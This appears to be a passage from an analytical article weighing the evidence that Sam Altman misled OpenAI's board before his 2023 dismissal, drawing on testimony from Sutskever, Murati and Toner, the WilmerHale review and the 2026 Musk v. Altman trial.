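The most direct accusation of lying concerned Toner. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. She said Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. The complaint was about how Altman lobbied, since wanting her to leave was not dishonest in itself. Sutskever testified that he too had thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the discussion of thezvi's post, some directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman and concluded that he had given one of them the misleading impression that another thought Toner should go.

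If that is accurate, Altman misled a director about board business, which is what the announcement alleged. But the directors have not published the notes, and a "misleading perception" could come from careless wording or from a lie.

Taylor and Summers did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is weak evidence of how he treated the previous board, because he had just been fired over candour and had every reason to be open with the new one.

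### The Altman memo

Sutskever opens his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that at the trial in May 2026 Sutskever confirmed he had written it.

Sutskever had already discussed these concerns with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled the memo in response. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

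His deposition of October 2025 describes several of the episodes in it:

| Episode | What Sutskever alleged | Whom Altman allegedly misled | Sutskever's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo | Altman lied about a lawyer's opinion | Murati | Murati |
| How the company would be run | Altman told two people conflicting things | Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki | Sutskever himself |
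| Daniela Amodei, a former executive, and Murati | Altman set them against each other | Not mainly a charge of deception | Murati |
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator | The firm pushed him out for similar behaviour | Not mainly a charge of deception | Murati, retelling a talk with a colleague, Brad Lightcap |

The people in the third column are colleagues. Sutskever was also a director, but in that episode he was complaining as a colleague that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him. The memo therefore supports the board's charge only indirectly, by giving the directors reason to doubt Altman's word on matters they could not check.

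The memo is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. It named people whom the directors might want to talk to, including the OpenAI executive Bob McGrew, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion among the directors about it. He had not approached Lightcap or Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo episode. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

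At least one allegation was later denied. Sutskever's account was that Altman had lost his job at Y Combinator for creating chaos, but Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm, has said that it would be wrong to say it fired Altman. According to Graham, Altman had to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. As thezvi pointed out, that leaves room for argument over whether Altman was "effectively fired", but it still differs considerably from Sutskever's account.

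Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. But when she asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he answered "No."

### The GPT-4 Turbo review

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up an internal review group, the Deployment Safety Board, to examine potentially risky models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. In the autumn of 2023, a question arose over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the group's review.

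Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had decided that a new model could skip the review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the review.

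This episode is the best supported in the memo, because the person Altman allegedly misled confirmed it under oath and had checked it at the time. However, she was a colleague rather than a member of the board.

According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner said in her deposition that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. If so, he made this statement to the board itself, about a matter it supervised. It is harder to settle whether the statement was false, because Altman might have been giving his own reading of the rules, whereas he could not honestly have told Murati that lawyers had reached a decision if they had not.

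Murati also said that she got the model reviewed, whereas Toner said that it was released without review. Perhaps the review came late, or Toner never heard about it. Sutskever, whose memo had told the directors about the episode, testified that he did not know whether the review took place.

Murati's other complaints were also about Altman's treatment of executives. She said that he was "not always" candid with her, and that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, so she evidently thought he could be less than candid with her and still be the right person for the job.

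### A "pattern of behavior", and Altman's reply

In her 2026 testimony about a "pattern of behavior", Toner cited resistance to the board's oversight, manipulation of its processes, and the concerns about management that two of Altman's senior colleagues had raised, as well as honesty and candour. McCauley gave a similar list and spoke of "repeated crisis events". She also said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports.

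On 12 May 2026, Altman testified under questioning by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

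That is a denial of intent, but in the coverage of his testimony Altman does not dispute the particular examples, such as the directors learning about ChatGPT from Twitter. The board's announcement did not accuse him of intending to deceive. A chief executive who often fails to mention important things is not consistently candid, whatever his motives. The charge is well supported in that weaker sense, because Toner and Zilis both testified that he did not inform the board about a major release. The stronger accusation, that he deliberately lied to the directors, still rests mainly on the word of the people who dismissed him.

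Altman also doubted that a lack of candour "was the full reason" for his dismissal. Toner's testimony partly supports him, since she also named resistance to oversight and poor management, which the announcement had combined with the lack of candour into a single complaint.

To support his doubt, Altman said that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He asked Murati in a text message that weekend why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which shows that he believed this at the time. Murati had just told him that the directors were convinced he should leave and had walked her through their reasons. Even if some directors did waver on Saturday, the staff revolt gave them a reason to want him back that had nothing to do with whether the charge was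 true.

### How deliberative was the review?

The four directors had not acted on impulse. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. BNN Bloomberg's sources described months of concern about Altman's manoeuvring and lack of transparency. Toner said that by the October dispute over her paper, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. They then asked for evidence and received the memo.

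Sutskever's testimony makes it doubtful that the board's "review process" formally tested the allegations, as the phrase suggests. He called the process "rushed", and as far as he knew, the directors did not interview the people who could have confirmed or corrected his memo. They did hear directly from Murati, their most important source. But she and Sutskever supplied most of the memo's evidence, and both had grievances of their own against Altman.

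The law firm WilmerHale conducted the most extensive inquiry into these events. It began on 8 December 2023 and finished three months later, after examining more than 30,000 documents and holding dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. The four directors had therefore taken outside advice at some stage, though OpenAI's summary does not name the advisers.

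WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to his dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. They had expected the change to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. These findings are hard to reconcile with the board's claim of a "deliberative review process", because they suggest that the directors' deliberations involved little review.

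The summary is more favourable to the old board than its reputation suggests. WilmerHale found that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors gave their real reasons. This does not establish that those reasons were correct, and the summary does not include a finding on whether Altman made a false statement to the board.

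The firm also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding does not rule out lies to the board, because a law firm could find that a chief executive had misled his directors and still leave the penalty to them. One commenter on thezvi's post inferred that WilmerHale must have found no such lies, because they would have made removal mandatory.

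OpenAI published only the review's summary, so outsiders cannot see the evidence or the reasoning. The reviewers also worked for a committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, which had an interest in a stable company and a chief executive in good standing. Zilis testified that what troubled her most about the aftermath was the firm's failure, in her view, to tell the public what really happened.

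There is also evidence in the review's favor. Taylor and Summers wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that both women gave the review ample input. WilmerHale also interviewed Sutskever, who later said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

The summary provides little information about Brockman because every published finding about the reasons for the events concerns Altman. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in both men.

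### Was safety a cause?

WilmerHale found that the board's decision did not stem from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This contradicted many observers' assumption in November 2023 that a technical advance had alarmed the directors.

Toner had said much the same before the review began. She told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust, and wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Murati described her criticisms of Altman as "completely management related".

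Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, and two of her examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board. One was GPT-4 Turbo. In the other, she said, the directors learned that Microsoft had released a version of a model without the safety board's approval. She objected that the directors could not supervise safety if they could not rely on what Altman told them about it. Her testimony is consistent with WilmerHale's finding, because a board can distrust its chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

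Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern necessitated Altman's replacement, and Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) presented their article as a rebuttal on safety. Their claim is broader than the published summary of the review, which rules out concerns about "product safety or security" as the origin of the decision but does not discuss whether Altman had described the company's safety procedures accurately.

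David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, testified at the trial that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo could prove those facts. His opinion explains why such conduct would matter to a nonprofit with a safety mission, but it is not evidence that Altman did this.

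### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without settling the question. After about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he filed in 2024, outside the three-year limit, and that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

The jury found that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" that the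 claims were late. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had been candid with his board, and a ruling on the merits might not have answered that question either. Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. Molo used the testimony about the 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's credibility.
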